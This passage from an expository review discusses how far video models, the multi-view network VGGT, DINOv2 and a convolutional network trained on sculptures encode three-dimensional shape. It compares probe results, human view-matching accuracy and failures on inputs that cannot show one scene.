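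With nine input photographs, the five systems based on diffusion averaged between 19 and 53 degrees of coverage on one collection of scenes. The other three, which predict an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, averaged 170, 94 and 27 degrees. COLMAP can fail on plain, shiny or repetitive surfaces, so low coverage does not always mean bad geometry. But a score that combined coverage with agreement between depth estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with human judges' ranking of the eight systems.

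### Reading geometry from video models

Encoding depth is more useful to a network trained on video than to one trained on single pictures. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further between frames than distant ones, so depth helps predict the next frame. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested whether video models contain this kind of information.

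They froze each model and trained a small transformer on its features for four frames. This probe estimated the depth of each pixel, the position of each visible point in a coordinate system shared by all four frames, and the movement of the camera. The shared coordinates make this a test of global geometry. If a car appears in two frames, the points on its roof should have the same coordinates in both.

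The table shows some of the results. The researchers normalised every scene to the same scale, so the errors have no units. The camera score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the estimated camera movements are within a few degrees of the true ones. Fast3R learned to reconstruct scenes from several pictures, and V-JEPA learned from video without generating any. CogVideoX, Open-Sora 2.0 and WAN2.1 generate video.

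| Model | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

WAN2.1-14B came close to Fast3R on objects and did better on scenes, even though it had not been trained on three-dimensional data. The object videos, unlike the scenes, came from a collection that Fast3R had trained on. Halving the probe's width increased every error but did not change the models' ranking, so the probe's power is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

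DINOv2, which learned from single images, was better than V-JEPA at estimating depth in scenes and at matching points between frames by the similarity of their features. But it was far worse at placing points in shared coordinates. A model can therefore match points consistently even when little global geometry can be read from its features.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers add noise to a frame before they read a diffusion model's features, which makes the features of the same point less alike. Features in video models may also reflect motion, which can change from frame to frame. The design also contributes to the difference, because DINOv2 processes each frame alone. Its features don't encode how one frame relates to another, so the probe has to compute this. The video models combine the frames before the probe receives the features.

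The correct answers came from VGGT, another reconstruction network, so a model whose errors resembled VGGT's could have had an advantage. Size does not explain the results. WAN2.1 with 14 billion parameters had a 23 per cent lower point error than the version with 1.3 billion, but it had also been trained on additional high-quality video. The larger CogVideoX did slightly worse than the smaller one. Huang and colleagues could only test published models, so they could not separate the effects of data, size and training goal.

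### Two views of one object, or two objects

Probes and reconstructions measure geometry in ways that are hard to compare with human vision. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues published a simpler test in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024). A typical trial has three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task is to pick the different object. The objects include chairs, tables and cars, as well as invented shapes with no name, so knowing an object's class often doesn't help. Bonnen and colleagues found that image models did much worse than people.

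Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, gave the same test to VGGT, a transformer that receives several pictures of a scene and learns to predict the depth of each pixel and the position of the camera. Its architecture has no built-in rules of geometry. The researchers did not train it on the task or on any of the test pictures, and compared its answers with those of more than 300 people in about 25,000 trials.

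On an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100 per cent, VGGT reached 83.0 per cent, people 78.9 and DINOv2 28.5. On trials with three pictures, where a guess is right a third of the time, those scores would correspond to about 89, 86 and 52 per cent correct. VGGT's lead over people was not statistically significant across the 21 sets of conditions (p = 0.11), but its lead over DINOv2 was very large.

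VGGT has no output for "different object", so the researchers used the confidence that it attaches to its depth estimates. For one pixel with a depth error e and a confidence c, training in simplified form makes the following quantity small:

c · e − α log c,

where α is a constant. The first term penalises confidence in a wrong estimate, and the second rewards confidence in general. The sum is smallest when c = α/e, so the network learns to be confident where it expects small errors. Two views of one object should make depth easier to estimate than pictures of two different objects.

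The researchers passed each pair of pictures through VGGT and averaged its confidence over the pixels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two views of a chair give a confidence of 8 together, and that pairing a different chair with the first view gives 5 and with the second gives 4. The pairs that include the first view then average 6.5, those with the second view 6, and those with the different chair 4.5. The different chair has the lowest average, so it is taken as the odd one out.

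For DINOv2, the researchers processed each picture separately, compared the resulting features with a fixed measure of similarity, and took the picture least similar to the other two as the answer. This makes the task harder, because DINOv2 has to encode each picture without any information about the others. VGGT can compare the back of a chair in one picture with the back in another while it is still processing both. Some of the 54.5-point gap may therefore come from the readout rather than from what the networks learned about form.

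VGGT receives its input from the same version of DINOv2, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as frozen. If it is frozen, its features must already contain enough information for VGGT's later layers to solve most trials, and the simple similarity measure does not capture it. A control that trained a small network to compare pairs of DINOv2 features would show how much of that information is easy to extract.

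VGGT's answers resembled human behaviour in other ways. When the researchers sorted trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence, people were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 92.5 per cent in the highest. People also took about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its late layers. Averaging over groups makes such relationships look more consistent than they are on single trials. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.16. They note that the match may arise because the same trials are hard for both people and VGGT, not because both use the same method.

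Of the four reconstruction networks tested, only VGGT matched people. DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3 also learned from several views but did worse, so multi-view training does not guarantee this result. In a few examples, the researchers chose a point in the first picture and traced which parts of the second picture VGGT attended to. It attended to the same part of the object, even though that part had moved in the image. VGGT seems to relate surfaces visible in both views, but these examples do not show that it could predict a side of the object that neither picture contains.

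### Geometry for scenes that do not exist

Paul and colleagues found a serious weakness in the same type of network. They gave VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Fast3R sets of pictures that could not be several views of one scene, including photographs of unrelated places, copies of a single photograph, and random noise. The networks still produced dense three-dimensional structure. In one test, about 89 per cent of the picture pairs came from different scenes and should have had no surface in common, but only 26 per cent had no overlap in DUSt3R's output.

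The result with copies is the least convincing of these failures, since a network can estimate some depth from a single photograph. The failures with unrelated places and noise are more convincing, since COLMAP found little or no support for a common scene in either case. The learned networks seem to have strong priors about what scenes look like, and to apply them even when the pictures don't support them.

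VGGT could still succeed on the view-matching task, because that task only requires a comparison. It may produce a false shape from pictures of two different chairs but assign it lower confidence than a shape from two views of one chair. Tests by Paul and colleagues suggest that such comparisons work in some cases but not others. They scored each VGGT reconstruction by whether points placed together had similar DINOv2 features. By their simplest measure, random mixtures of scenes scored worse than real scenes in all seven tests, as they should. Sets with one unrelated picture scored worse than real scenes in only four of the seven, and pure noise scored better in all seven.

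This measure does not use VGGT's own confidence, so it does not directly show how the readout in the other study would behave. Every trial of the view-matching task contains a matching pair, so the network never has to reject all three pictures. Adding trials with three different objects and the answer "none match" would test whether VGGT can recognise that there is no common object to reconstruct.

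### A convolutional network trained on sculptures

VGGT and DINOv2 are transformers, so their results cannot show whether a convolutional network could learn the same things. In an earlier study, *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*, Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) used a model closer to ordinary classifiers. They took VGG-M, a small convolutional network already trained on ImageNet labels, and trained it further to judge 12 properties of solid shape, such as whether an object has flat surfaces, holes, thin parts or mirror symmetry.

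The researchers used 143,000 photographs of 2,197 modern sculptures. With everyday objects, a network could recognise a train and infer that it has flat sides. Sculptures make this shortcut less useful, because a sculptor can make a flat person. But artists have recognisable styles, so the researchers tested the network only on sculptors whose work it had never seen.

Their scores measure how often the network would rank a random object with a property above one without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The network averaged 72.3. It scored 82.8 on flat surfaces and 87.0 on whether a sculpture was mostly empty space, but only 60.8 on mirror symmetry and 60.3 on whether the object was about as wide and deep as it was tall. The researchers suggest that the harder properties may require comparisons across the whole picture, while a network can judge others by adding up local evidence. This cannot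 be the full explanation, because the network scored only 56.9 on cylindrical surfaces, which are a more local property.

To find out which cues the network used, the researchers rendered grey objects that changed gradually from a sphere to a cube. The network's estimate of flatness rose as the objects became more cube-like, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then made impossible objects that had the outline of one shape and the shading of another. Changing only the shading moved the estimate by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing only the outline moved it by about 0.15. A marble-like surface pattern also changed the estimate, presumably because most marble statues are not flat, but the true shape had a larger effect.

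In a further test, similar to the view-matching task, the network had to determine whether two photographs showed the same sculpture from different viewpoints. The researchers compared several versions of VGG-M on all pairs and on a harder subset that excluded matching pairs a very simple image description could identify.

| Features | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels only | 88.9 | 80.0 |
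| Further training on the 12 properties | 89.8 | 82.5 |
| Further training on properties and matching views | 92.3 | 86.9 |
| Best older method without a neural network | 78.0 | 61.9 |

The version in the third row had an additional training goal. For a photograph a, another view p of the same sculpture and a photograph n of a different one, its penalty was

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 0.1, 0),

where D is the squared distance between their features. The penalty disappears once the other view is closer than the different sculpture by at least 0.1. This goal directly rewards the network for giving similar features to different views.

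The first row is good evidence that training on ImageNet labels produces features that help match views of unfamiliar objects, but it does not show that those features describe solid form. Two views of a sculpture can share local curves and materials, and many of the final network's mistakes involved different works by the same artist in the same material. But some sculptures exist in several copies in different places and materials, which makes a match based on surface alone less likely.

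The architecture stayed nearly the same across the first three rows, so the differences come mostly from further training. Training the network on shape added 2.5 points on hard pairs, and training it to match views brought the total gain to 6.9. Some of that gain may come from training on 109,000 more photographs of sculptures, whatever the task. To separate the effect of the photographs from that of the tasks, the researchers could have trained a control network on the same photographs to predict something unrelated to form, such as the material.

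They also cite a comparison by David Eigen and Rob Fergus, who trained convolutional networks with the same architecture to predict either depth or surface normals in indoor scenes. Normals calculated from the predicted depth were wrong by 30.3 degrees on average, compared with 20.9 degrees for normals predicted directly. The network evidently learned normals better when trained to predict them. Architecture also mattered in the sculpture study, though less. Replacing VGG-M with the deeper VGG-16 raised the average score on the 12 properties from 72.3 to 74.4.

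### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

Fouhey and colleagues show that a convolutional network can learn some properties of solid shape, so convolution cannot fully explain why ordinary classifiers show only weak evidence of three-dimensional form. The more likely cause is that predicting the labels does not require learning it. But the sculpture study is the only one of these comparisons that starts from an ordinary convolutional classifier, and its gains were modest.

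The gap between VGGT and DINOv2 is much harder to apply to ResNet-50. VGGT has about a billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as ResNet-50, and it learned from depth measurements and known camera positions as well as pictures. It also receives several pictures at once, whereas a standard classifier receives one and so cannot compare views as it processes its input. Bonnen and colleagues did not report a score for a network trained only on labels, and DINOv2's 28.5 per cent cannot substitute for it because DINOv2 learned without labels.

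Bonnen and colleagues also tested masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of single pictures, with the same similarity measure that they used for DINOv2. No version performed nearly as well as people. The measure may again have missed information that another readout could find, but the result does not support the idea that learning to predict pixels automatically produces features that group views of one object. Models that received several views or frames did better. In their training, depth and camera movement help to predict one picture from another.

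A fair comparison would train three copies of the same ResNet-50 on the same object videos. One would be trained to name the object, another to fill in missing pixels, and the third to predict one view from another. All three would then be evaluated on the view-matching test with new objects and the same readout. If only the third copy succeeded, the training goal would be the likely reason. If all three failed, the cause would more probably be the architecture or the amount of data.
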